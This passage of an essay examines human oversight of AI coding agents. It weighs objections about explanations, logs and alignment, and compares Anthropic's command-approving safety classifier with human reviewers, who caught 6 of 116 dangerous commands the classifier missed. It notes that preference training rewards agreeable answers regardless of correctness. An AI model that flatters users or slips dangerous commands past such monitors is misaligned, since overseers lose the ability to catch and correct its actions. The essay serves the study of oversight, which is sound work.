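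The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that people rarely read every detail and that an explanation can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such a system, and that training on users' preferences rewards fluent, agreeable answers whether or not they are right.

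Their evidence that skills decline is weaker than their confidence suggests. One study they cite measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, a very different task from reviewing commands. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, says that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real work. It finds that most earlier papers rely on either artificial checking tasks or theoretical arguments.

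The argument about lost practice applies to auto mode. A user who seldom sees a prompt gets little practice, and the fallback then gives that user the cases that the agent and the classifier couldn't resolve. But showing users every prompt wouldn't fix this, since the testers got worse as they saw more prompts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular exercises without AI, limits on what an agent may do alone, and automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. Anthropic has built something close to the last two.

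Anthropic compared its classifier with the weakest form of human review, a long run of single commands. A fairer trial would include a group that reviewed finished pieces of work on their own projects, with breaks, and would count both the harmless work they rejected and the dangerous work they caught. These reviewers would be worth having even if they didn't match the classifier's 89%, as long as they caught a good share of the commands it allowed. Anthropic's testers caught 6 out of 116 of those.
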